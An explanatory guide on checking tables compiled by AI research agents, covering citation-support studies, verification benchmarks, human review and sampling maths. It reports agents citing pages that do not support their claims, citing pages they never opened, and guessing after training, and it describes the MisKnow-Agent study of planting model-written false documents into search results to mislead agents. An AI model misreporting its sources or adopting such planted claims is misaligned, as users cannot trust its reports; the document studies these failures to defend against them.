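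Training can make a model more likely to answer without evidence. Yang and colleagues trained a model with a score of zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, which encourages guessing. On questions whose evidence they had removed, the model abstained 47% of the time before training and only 3% to 14% afterwards.

They then changed the score to +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - \lambda(1-p)$, so the agent should answer only when

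$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 9%. The manager's costs gave much higher thresholds of 98.75% for revenue and 50% for the chief executive, which correspond to $\lambda$ values of 79 and 1.

A threshold works only if the agent can tell which answers are doubtful. After the full *EchoSpec* training, which also taught the agent to search beyond copies, the agent abstained on 37.6% of the questions without evidence and 27.8% of those with it. If those rates applied to a table with 40 unavailable values and 160 available ones, the agent would correctly leave about 15 of the unavailable values blank, invent or guess the other 25 or so, and needlessly leave about 44 of the available ones blank. These were hard questions for a small model, so a stronger agent may well do better.

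Leaving out a disputed figure, even for good reason, can annoy a user who needs one number to sort or add up. The table can give a best estimate in one column and the range or the word "disputed" in the next, so that the user can sort by the estimate and still see the doubt. The range is often enough for the decision, since a revenue of 12 to 14 million is above a 10 million threshold whichever figure is right.

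## Automated checks during the search and on the finished table

A program can check a cell against its cited page, other sources, or the rest of the table. Tarnwick's founding year of 1987 passes the check against its cited page because the trade directory gives that year. A search for other sources might find the newspaper item that implies 1978, or return the directory again. The rest of the table can expose the error only if it includes another date for the firm.

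### Does the cited page support the cell?

The pages an AI model cites often don't support its claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations. A program split each report into claims, fetched the pages cited for them, and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the subject, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

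These rates may be somewhat low, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judging model was uncertain. An earlier benchmark, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), found support for 78% to 94% of claims. A table with a source address for each cell shows which claim each citation belongs to.

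Longer searches made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150. The share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked. They think the models had too much material to track accurately. An agent with 200 cells to fill should therefore check each value against its source page when it accepts the value, rather than after all the lookups.

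**Judging by a fixed list of tests.** *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 search tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget, and a separate judging program for each task. One language-model component of the program extracts names, prices and web addresses from the agent's answer, and another compares each statement with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. Each test gives 0 or 1, and the program combines the results in a tree with 50 nodes on average and 603 at most.

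Some tests are critical, which means that failing one gives the whole branch a score of zero. If a branch $v$ has critical tests $K$ and other tests $N$, its score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any test in } K \text{ scores below 1} \\ \text{the average score of } N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A branch with only critical tests scores 1 if it passes them all. For the pump table, each firm could be a branch, with "makes industrial pumps in the region" as a critical test and the five attributes as ordinary ones. A firm that qualifies and has four of the five attributes correct would score 0.8, while a firm outside the region would score 0 even if all five were correct. The purchasing manager could also make revenue a critical test.

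To check how reliable the judging programs were, a person repeated 720 of their tests and disagreed with 35 results. That person and one of the developers then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to the person's mistakes and seven to the programs' mistakes. Four of those seven occurred because the relevant text was hidden in a collapsed section of a web page. This gives the programs an accuracy of 99.0%, although the review wouldn't have found mistakes that the person and a program both made.

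In the last disagreement, an agent had given a year as 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The program passed the answer because its rule requires only one supporting page. Under the same rule, the program would pass 1987 for Tarnwick even if the agent cited both the directory and the newspaper item that contradicts it.

The benchmark took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. That much work is reasonable for a test that many agents will take, but not for a table one manager will use once.

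**Letting a model write the tests.** The verifier that Liu, Li and Tan (2026), in *LongSearchEval*, describe doesn't need hand-written tests. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, derives the requirements from the request and divides the answer into groups, such as one firm with its details. It opens only the pages that the agent cited and gives each group one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
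| Correct | The cited pages support every requirement |
| Incorrect | A requirement has no support, or the citation is missing |
| Unverifiable | None of the cited pages would load |

Liu and colleagues ran 16 models on 100 tasks. On average, the verifier labelled 68% of the best model's groups as correct and 33% of the weakest model's. A human reviewer agreed with the verifier's labels for 94.5% of 946 groups, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other on a smaller sample.

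The reviewers also worked from the cited pages, so their agreement doesn't show that the values were true. By default, the verifier gives no preference to official or primary sources. If the cited pages disagree, it considers them together and must choose one of the three labels, none of which means "conflict". A false value therefore counts as correct if the cited page supports it and the group meets the other requirements. The manager can partly prevent this by naming the preferred source in the request, for example "revenue from the accounts filed with the company register", because the verifier then treats that source as a requirement.

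The tests also vary, because the model writes new ones for every run. It wrote the same number of requirements in all 16 runs for only one of the 100 tasks. Two agents that return the same table may therefore face different tests, so a manager who wants to compare them should first settle on one list of requirements for both.

The system also searches the agent's record for steps related to each incorrect group. The reviewers confirmed 311 of 317 such links, but the links show only where related material appeared, not where the agent went wrong. In the reviewers' sample, the system had flagged 349 steps, and a stricter audit found no step in which the agent had explicitly committed to an error.

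### Do other sources confirm the value?

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that agents should fact-check what they retrieve. Searching is pointless unless web pages can change an agent's conclusions. But an agent can rarely tell from a page's wording whether its claims are true, and language models can write false text in a trustworthy style. The agent therefore needs evidence from outside the page, and fact-checkers already have methods for finding it.

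Schlichtkrull proposes five steps, which would apply to the pump table roughly as follows:

1. Choose which claims to check. Revenues come first because errors in them cost the most.
2. Search for evidence, including fact-checks that others have already published.
3. Look into the source. A directory might turn out to copy its entries from old catalogues.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a rule for missing or conflicting evidence.
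5. Tell the user what the agent decided and why.

He tested 19 models on 60 invented documents, such as appeals from fake charities and advertisements for useless products. The models had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for a user, and on average they included 88%. The rate fell to 39% when the model also received a sentence refuting the document, to 15% when it received a critical description of the source, and to 5% when it received both.

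Warnings about the source worked better than refutations, so an agent might benefit from looking up the publisher as well as the fact. But the test supplied the refutations and warnings, and finding them is usually the hard part. The test also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The best automated fact-checkers Schlichtkrull cites, from 2024, judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly.

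Newer systems search more thoroughly. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks claims in research reports against other documents, whether or not the report cites them. The agent searches for relevant documents, summarises each one, and asks follow-up questions about details the summary left out. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget, then labels the claim supported, contradictory or inconclusive. On the paper's benchmark, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older checker that relies on short extracts. The follow-up questions could recover details like the "probably" and the footnote on the directory's page.

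*DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its checking agent to verify only the key statements in a report and label each one right, wrong or unknown. For a table, it is better to choose in advance which columns to check, because an agent left to pick the "key" cells might check the revenues of the ten largest firms and skip those close to the manager's threshold.

### When the checker searches the same pages

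All these methods rely on the search for other sources to find better evidence. MisKnow-Agent (Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) shows what can happen when the search results include the false documents.

Each of 100 research questions was paired with one false conclusion. For a question about simulating catalysts in an electric field, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new command that solved the problem and that 92% of research groups already used it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote documents supporting each false conclusion, in the form of research papers, news reports, blogs and social media posts. The documents were attributed to invented institutions with high, medium or low authority.

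The researchers confirmed by hand that every conclusion was false. They also had five models with web search judge each document, and kept only the 5,933 documents that all five recognised as false. They added these to the search results of two open research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running with three models. They counted a report as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than just mentioning it.

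One planted document raised the adoption rate from 0% to 54.7%, averaged over the six combinations of program and model. The rate was only a little higher with three documents (61.0%) or five (58.3%). Rank also made little difference. The rate was 66.2% when the false documents were at the top of the search results and 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

**Timing.** The stage at which the documents appeared mattered most:

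| When the false documents appeared | WebThinker | DeerFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 27.7% | 53.3% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 38.7% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last results, just before writing | 87.7% | 83.3% | 85.5% |

An early false document can lose its influence as the agent finds better ones, but a late one goes almost directly into the report. Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from how often the agent saw the false documents, because in later searches they appeared only if they matched a query. That can't explain the low rate for the first search, where the researchers inserted them directly.

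**Source and style.** The agents adopted the false conclusion more often when the document's apparent publisher had more authority, in 61.0% of reports with a high-authority institution, 57.7% with medium and 46.2% with low. The form of the document had a larger effect, with rates of 61.0% for research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news reports and 37.5% for social media posts. However, the "high-authority" institutions were invented and had only impressive names, so an agent that looked one up might have found that it didn't exist.

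**Missing a false document or rejecting it.** The adoption rate is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document, multiplied by the share of those in which it then adopted the conclusion. For the model Intern-S1-Pro, the two programs compare as follows:

$$\text{DeerFlow: } 0.940 \times 0.809 = 0.76 \qquad \text{WebThinker: } 0.720 \times 0.764 = 0.55$$

WebThinker looks much safer, mostly because it retrieved false documents in fewer tasks. When it did retrieve one, it adopted the document's conclusion nearly as often as the other program did. With Qwen3.5, by contrast, both programs nearly always retrieved a false document, and WebThinker did better because it adopted fewer of the conclusions.

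The researchers couldn't change the search results of Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial product, so they gave it the documents directly as local sources and left its online search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. When the three documents came from low-authority institutions, the rate was 8%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because a research product may reasonably give extra weight to documents a user supplies.

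### Why the defences only partly worked

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. One was a prompt telling the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it. Unlike the most effective instructions in *DRNoise*, this prompt didn't describe what the false documents would look like.

The other defence was a second agent that checked the finished report. It picked out the claims that affected the conclusion and searched for evidence on each. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

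| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range over three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both the prompt and the checking agent worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both, 57% with the prompt alone and 58% with the checking agent alone. That difference could easily be chance with 100 reports per test, but the results show no benefit from combining the two defences for this model.

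The checking agent did much worse than the five models, which had recognised every one of these documents as false. Their perfect record was guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded any document that even one of the five accepted. The five models also had an easier task, since each judged a single document and could compare it with a web where nobody had published the invented claim.

The checking agent searched the same pool of documents as the first agent, including the false ones. A search for evidence on a false claim is quite likely to return the documents written to support it. By default there were up to three of these, and they could look like independent confirmation even though they all had the same evidence root. The checking agent also ran on the same model as the first agent, so the same content might mislead both.

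A checker for the pump table would have a similar problem with 1987 if its search returned the trade directory and pages that copied it. Excluding the pages already cited and their copies, or sending the checker to a specific source such as the company register, seems likely to help, but Zhu and colleagues tested only a checker that shared the first agent's pool.

Their percentages aren't error rates for ordinary tables, because a language model wrote the documents specifically to persuade, and the default test used the most convincing kind, research papers from high-authority institutions. The agents also wrote reports with one main conclusion each, so it's unclear whether an agent looking up 200 short facts would be more or less easily misled.

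### Do the table's own values fit together?

A program can test the finished table without any further searching. Most of the useful tests are simple arithmetic:

A **range check** tests whether a figure is plausible, such as revenue per employee. Tarnwick has revenue of 11.2 million euros and 62 employees, or about 181,000 euros per employee. If an agent missed the words "in thousands" in the accounts and entered revenue of 11,200 euros, the result would be 181 euros per employee, which is obviously wrong. But if it entered the group's 90 employees instead of Tarnwick's 62, the result would be about 124,000 euros, which is plausible, so the error would pass the check.

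**Total.** If the 40 revenues add up to 944 million and the trade association puts the sector at 950 million, the column is probably about right. If the agent used the parent group's revenue for ten firms and this added 220 million, the total would be 1,164 million, which would reveal the error even though every value matched its page. An outdated 9.4 million for Tarnwick would lower the total by only 0.2%, too little to notice. The test works only if the association counts the same firms over the same period.

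**Date.** A firm's founding year shouldn't be later than its date of incorporation. If the register lists Tarnwick's incorporation in 1983, a founding year of 1987 fails the test. This is one of the few tests that could catch the original error, but the manager would have to ask for the date of incorporation as an extra column, and the test wouldn't reveal that the right year is 1978. A few firms will fail even though their founding year is correct, for example because the founders bought an unused company that somebody else had registered earlier.

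**Repeated values.** If six of the 40 firms in a table have 1900 as their founding year, the source probably uses that year as a placeholder. Two rows with the same register number probably describe the same firm.

These tests all miss some kinds of error. If a merge shifts the rows so that each firm gets the next firm's details, revenue per employee still looks normal because both numbers moved together, and the total hardly changes. Checking that the cited page names the right firm would catch the shift.

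Another option is to ask a language model to look for errors in the table. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on tables with five kinds of planted error: missing values, invalid values, outliers, inconsistent formats and logical contradictions. The models had to find the errors that affected a given question and, in a separate test, answer the question.

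Whether the models found the errors depended partly on the order of the rows. GPT-5 Mini found all the errors 43.9% of the time when the rows containing them were at the top of the table, and 60.6% of the time when the same rows were at the bottom. All three models did better when the rows with errors were at the bottom, and also when those rows were close together. The effects were mostly smaller when the models could inspect the table with code. Row order doesn't affect a fixed rule in a program, which is a good reason to write the range, total and date tests as code.

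Finding the errors was also only part of the task. The researchers gave the models the original table, a table with the relevant errors marked, and a table that people had already repaired. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly when they could run code:

| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
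| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, which could be chance. Repairing them raised it by a further 39 to 59 points. The models could calculate the answers from a clean table, but often failed to correct or exclude a bad value even when it was marked.

A person who sees a cell marked "disputed" will probably be careful with its value, but a model that later adds up the column may not be. If the manager plans to give the table to another model, the instructions should specify how to treat such cells, for example by calculating the total once with the lower value and once with the higher.

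Zhang and colleagues also tried showing a model five copies of the table, each with the rows in a different order, and combining the errors it reported. Qwen Plus found all the relevant errors in 78.7% of tables this way, compared with 58.9% when it read the original order five times. But it also raised false alarms in 10 of the 13 tables that had no errors relevant to the question. In a further step, they gave the model instructions for verifying and handling the reported errors. Together, the two steps raised accuracy on the questions by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models.

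A reader could detect the planted errors from the table alone. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice a plausible false value copied from a page, such as a founding year of 1987 when the correct year is 1978.

### Where to place each check

Each check works best at a different stage:

| Check | When to run it | What it can catch | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
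| The cited page supports the cell | When the agent accepts the value, and again after the merge | Invented or misread values, another firm's page, shifted rows | A false value that the page states |
| Other sources confirm the value | Before the merge for costly columns, and for any value that arrives late | A false value that a better source contradicts | A false value that all the pages in the checker's pool repeat |
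| The table's values fit together | After the merge and after every correction | Wrong units, impossible dates, duplicates, large biases in a total | A plausible false value |

Values found late in a search, such as those from A-MapReduce's second search for empty cells, often come from weaker pages, and no later search will turn up evidence against them. If agents treat late evidence in a table as they did in the reports of Zhu and colleagues, a false page is most likely to introduce an error in these cells. It would be sensible to check them separately, even if that delays the table.

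The program also needs a rule for cells that fail a check. Suppose that 4 of the 200 cells are wrong, and that a checker correctly judges 95% of the wrong cells and 95% of the right ones. On average, it will flag 3.8 of the wrong cells and 9.8 of the 196 right ones, so more than two thirds of its flags will be false alarms.

For revenue, the flags are still worth acting on because, given the manager's costs, deleting flagged values is worthwhile if even one flag in 80 is right. For the chief executive, at least half of the flags would have to be right. The checker shouldn't simply replace a flagged value with its own, because most flagged values are correct. A replacement should go through the same checks as the original.

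Most of these checks start from a value that is already in the table, so they can't detect a missing firm. The comparison with the trade association's total is an exception, because the column will fall well short of that total if the largest firm's row is missing. A small firm's absence would barely change the column's sum, so the manager would have to compare the list of names with the company register to notice it.

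## Human review: what to check and how much

After the automated checks, a person still has to deal with the flagged cells and decide how far to trust the rest. People also make many mistakes at this work. Wong and colleagues asked ten people to complete two WideSearch tables each, working alone with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. The participants got 20% of the tables entirely right. Their item F1 was 82.4 and their row F1 was 69.2.

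GPT-5.6 Sol's item F1 and success rate on OpenRouter's leaderboard are almost the same as the human scores, though the comparison is rough because those come from only 20 tables. It still suggests that a large table redone by one person won't be a reliable standard for judging the agent's version.

In a separate study, 30 annotators worked on 100 tasks, two to a task. On average, the more accurate of the two took 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages. Wong and colleagues write that several people who cross-check each other's work can reach nearly 100%, but they don't report a separate test of this. Their reference tables came from the same kind of repeated cross-checking, so a group that works this way will tend to agree with those tables.

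### How often people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who always do. A quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources. Those who don't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save.

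About 11% check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That won't help much with a table, where a mistaken 1987 looks as normal as the correct 1978.

Browsing records show much less checking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources, and most Google searches matter less than a purchasing decision.

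In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even then, the highest click rate on references was about 12%, for ChatGPT. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

Researchers who use AI tools for their work don't click much either. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports an average click rate of 5.5% for question-answering reports that a language model judged good and 3.8% for those it judged poor. Users therefore clicked less in the reports where a check was more likely to find a problem, perhaps because they mostly click to read further.

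The agent may not have opened the cited page either. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Luna model opened 9–19% of the links it cited and its Sol model opened 16–30%, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened under 4%, but they may have read more of the cited pages than this suggests, because their search results contain page content that the researchers couldn't inspect.

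*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested what makes people check a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and their prior trust in chatbots mattered more than anything about the answer. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style. The purchasing manager therefore has good reason to decide in advance which cells to check, rather than leave it to the reviewer's instincts.

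Participants who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose where to look, so the result doesn't establish that consulting a second AI system is the better method. It does show that a reviewer can search the web and still accept a wrong answer.

### Two people instead of one

Systematic reviews in medicine gather all the trials on a question, and reviewers copy the results from papers into tables. Guidelines recommend double extraction, in which two people do this independently and then settle their differences. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with about 100 postgraduate students in China. Each student extracted four numbers from each of 20 trials: the size of each of the two patient groups, and how many patients in each group had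 a certain side effect. Then 43 pairs of students compared their tables and discussed the disagreements.

| | Before comparing | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cells, drug trials | 36.3% | 24.1% |
| Wrong cells, other trials | 34.1% | 20.8% |
| Trials with a wrong number | 52.1% | 29.5% |
| Trials with numbers matched to the wrong group | 10.2% | 12.7% |

If the two members of a pair made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of cells ($0.35^2$). If they then corrected every cell that only one of them had wrong, at most that 12% would remain. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, so the pairs must often have made mistakes on the same cells or settled on the wrong value. Comparing tables also didn't reduce the errors where a number was put in the wrong group, which is like putting a revenue in the wrong firm's row.

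The students were working in a second language, so experts would probably make fewer mistakes. The trial also had no group in which one person checked the work again, so some of the improvement may come from checking twice rather than from having a second person.

Zhu and colleagues summarise two earlier trials that compared double extraction with a cheaper method, in which one person extracts the data and another verifies it. Buscemi and colleagues found error rates of 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for verification in 2006, and Li, Saldanha and colleagues found 15% and 16% in 2019. Having the second person extract the data independently appears to have only a small advantage over verification.

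Even careful reviews of this research contain errors. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives the result of the 2006 trial as a "risk difference" of 21.7%, which would normally mean 21.7 percentage points. The two rates are only 3.2 points apart, and 21.7% is the relative difference, as a footnote to the review's own table correctly states. The error appeared even though one reviewer had extracted the data and a second had verified it. If an agent copied 21.7 points into a table, a person who checked the cell against the cited page would pass it.

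The student trial is also easy to count twice. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, is the journal version of a 2023 preprint. The two versions list different first authors but have the same title, error rates and registration number, so they are a single source of evidence.

Mathes and colleagues suggest using double extraction only for the data on which a review's conclusions depend. In the pump table, those are the revenues. Checking only for typing errors would miss most mistakes, because they happen earlier, when values are taken from the source. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* gives pooled error rates of 6.57% for taking values from medical records, 0.29% for typing data in once and 0.14% for typing it in twice.

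An AI system could replace one of the two people extracting the data. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data and that a second person compares the results. The second person can then focus on disagreements, but the comparison can't catch a false value that both the first person and the AI copied.

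### Reviewing what an agent has drafted

Letting AI produce the first draft doesn't seem to make the final result worse when a person verifies it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with extraction done entirely by people, using 9,341 data items in six ongoing systematic reviews. When a person verified a draft by Claude, 9.0% of the items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%), and most errors in both cases were omissions. The AI draft saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

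When a person verifies the data a model extracts, checking still takes most of the time. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with the model and human verification, and about 240 minutes by hand.

In those studies the model worked from papers that people had already selected. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that finds its own sources. The agent searched databases and the web for the achievements of ten medical researchers, such as grants, news coverage and influence on policy. For each of its 507 findings, two staff members who normally handle this reporting opened the source and independently accepted, edited or rejected the finding.

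Both reviewers kept 414 of the 507 findings (81.7%). Of the 93 that at least one rejected, nearly half had a sourcing problem: 33 had a weak source, eight had no source, and four had a broken or mismatched link. Most of the others overstated an activity's impact or the researcher's part in it.

The reviewers agreed on whether to keep or reject 88% of the findings, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, because both kept most of them. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 31. One reviewer working alone would have kept 42 of the 93, and the other would have kept 20. Some of these decisions were judgement calls, but the result can depend a lot on who does the review.

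Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher checking a median of 44.5 findings, or about 19 seconds per finding. That is probably enough time to see what kind of page the source is and whether it supports the finding, but not to search for other evidence, so a false statement on a respectable page could easily have passed. Staff estimate that the work would take 15 hours by hand, but part of the time saved comes from skipping that search.

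The reviewers also added nothing to the agent's list, although they could have. In a separate test on the same ten people, the agent had missed 18% to 24% of the profile pages that it or a human searcher found. Reviewers who start from a finished list seem to remove entries more readily than they look for missing ones.

### How many cells to sample

If $K$ of a table's $N$ cells are wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ cells includes at least one of them is

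$$P = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For the 200-cell pump table, at half an hour per cell, this gives:

| Cells checked | Hours | 4 scattered errors | 10 errors from one sub-agent's revenues | A whole column of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 34.6% | 66.0% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 68.7% | 94.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 105 | 52.5 | 95.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small sample is very good at finding clustered errors but poor at finding scattered ones. The table overstates how well sampling works for scattered errors, because finding one doesn't reveal the others. Checking 20 cells finds 0.4 errors out of 4 on average, and checking 105 finds 2.1.

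*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking 25% of the values when a tool extracts them directly from a known paper. Here that would be 50 of the 200 cells. If all 50 were right, up to 10 cells in the table could still be wrong (at 95% confidence). That many errors may be acceptable for headcounts but not for revenues. An agent that searches the open web also has more ways to go wrong than a tool working from a known paper.

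These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong cell in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half, the chance of finding at least one of 4 scattered errors by checking 20 cells falls from 34.6% to 18.6%. A reviewer who only compares each cell with its cited page will find no source errors, so the reviewer also has to consult other evidence, such as the local newspaper in Tarnwick's case.

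The manager can make a check of 20 cells more effective by spreading them evenly across the table. Four sub-agents each filled five columns for ten firms, so the table has 20 blocks of ten cells. If the reviewer checks one random cell from each block, the sample is certain to include an error when a whole column is wrong, when everything from one sub-agent is wrong, or when one sub-agent reported all its revenues in the wrong currency. With a simple random sample, the chance of catching the wrong currency is only 66%. For scattered errors, the two methods are about equally good.

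### What to check first

Random sampling treats all cells alike, but the reviewer usually knows something about which ones are risky. A plan for the pump table might look like this:

| Step | What to check | Cells | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four cells from each of three pages that supplied many values | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | Disputed cells and cells with a single source, where an error matters | 8 | 4 |
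| 3 | Revenues below 10 million that don't come from filed accounts | 15 | 7.5 |
| 4 | A random sample of the rest | 20 | 10 |
| | Total | 55 | 27.5 |

**Pages that supplied many values** come first because checking one value helps a reviewer judge dozens of cells. Such pages are probably common in large tables. WideSearch's tables average about 1,470 cells, and the annotators used 44 pages per task, or roughly 33 cells per page. If a page is wrong throughout, checking any one of its values against better evidence will reveal the problem. If a page supplied 40 values and half are wrong, checking four at random will find at least one error 94.7% of the time.

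Checking a page can be worthwhile even if checking a single cell isn't. Tracing a founding year takes half an hour, and a wrong one wastes only 15 minutes of the manager's time. But if a directory supplied 40 founding years and all of them are wrong, they waste ten hours. Checking four of them takes two hours, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that the directory is wrong throughout. The threshold is 2.5% for a page that supplied 40 headcounts, where each error wastes two hours, and about 0.1% for one that supplied 40 revenues.

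It also helps to pick some firms deliberately. If the directory gives dates of incorporation as founding dates, the error will show up for a firm that spent years as a partnership first, but not for one that incorporated in its first year. A firm that belongs to a larger group is the best test of whether the revenue on a page is the firm's or the group's.

**Disputed cells** are often quick to settle, because the agent has already found the competing values and the reviewer only has to read the source pages. Tarnwick's founding year can stay disputed, since settling it isn't worth half an hour of the reviewer's time. A cell with a single source needs less attention if that source is the original, such as the filed accounts.

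**High-stakes cells** warrant a check by a second person, or by a reviewer who looks up the figure without seeing the agent's value. The 15 revenues in the plan are those where an error could wrongly rule out a supplier. If the manager also wants to rank the firms or add up the column, the other revenues need tracing too.

**The random sample** should come from the 165 cells that the earlier steps didn't cover. Only this step gives a fair estimate of the remaining errors, because the reviewer chose the other cells for being suspicious or important. The estimate is rough, because even if all 20 sampled cells are right, as many as 21 of the 165 could still be wrong, again at 95% confidence.

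None of these steps will find a missing firm. To find one, the reviewer can take names from a list that the agent didn't use, such as the exhibitors at a trade fair, and look for them in the table. If the table omits 10% of eligible firms and the list is a fair sample of them, at least one of 20 names will be missing from the table about 88% of the time. Looking up the names takes minutes, but confirming that an absent firm belongs in the table can take longer.

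### What the reviewer needs to see

The record behind each cell may have a dozen fields, and showing them all would slow the reviewer down. Arvan and colleagues deliberately left out details that wouldn't help their reviewers decide. Their workbook had one row per finding, with the source, the agent's reasoning, and a choice of actions. For the pump table, the most useful items are probably these:

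- the value, with its year and definition
- the passage it came from, with a link to the full page
- any other values the agent found
- whether the agent opened the page or only saw a search result
- how many other cells came from the same page
- the date on which the agent read it

Showing reviewers the agent's reasoning may do more harm than good. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-written answers: the full document, a few retrieved passages, and an explanation from a language model. With the explanation, people accepted the AI's answers more often and trusted the AI that wrote them more, though they didn't trust the explanation more than the other aids. For lists and summaries, people were slightly less accurate with either the passages or the explanation than with the full document.

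It therefore seems sensible to show the passage first, keep the full page one click away, and hide the agent's reasoning until the reviewer has decided. For Tarnwick, the passage would include the word "probably", but the footnote appears only on the full page.

The date of the search matters because a value that was correct then can look wrong later. One question Yazan and colleagues used was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana had overtaken it by 29 November. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a chief executive's name two months after the search may find that someone else now has the job. The cell then needs an update, but the agent made no mistake.

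### When to reject the table

The manager should set a rule before the review starts, because it is tempting to explain away errors in a table that is otherwise finished. One simple rule is to reject the table if two or more of 20 randomly chosen cells are wrong. For scattered errors in the 200 cells, it works like this:

| Wrong cells in the table | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 5% |
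| 10 (5%) | 26% |
| 20 (10%) | 62% |
| 40 (20%) | 94% |

The rule rarely rejects a table that is 98% correct and nearly always rejects one that is 80% correct, but it is unreliable in between. A manager who can't accept a table with 5% of its cells wrong needs a larger sample or a stricter rule. Rejecting a table after a single error would catch 66% of tables with 10 wrong cells, but it would also reject 35% of those with 4.

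No sample of the revenue column is large enough, because one wrong cell in 40 is an error rate of 2.5%, and the tolerable rate is 0.25%. If the reviewer finds a wrong revenue figure, the manager should have the whole column traced or stop using it for the decision.

Before rejecting a whole table, the reviewer should find out whether its errors have a common cause. Two wrong headcounts from the same page are a reason to check that page and perhaps replace the headcount column, but the other columns may be fine. Two errors from the same sub-agent are a reason to check the other cells it filled in. If the errors have no common cause, there are probably more throughout the table, and the reviewer can't find them without checking every cell.

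Some tables aren't worth sampling. If the links are missing or the cited pages don't contain the values, the reviewer has to research each cell from the beginning, and the agent's work saves little time. The same is true if a quick check against an outside list shows that the table leaves out many firms.

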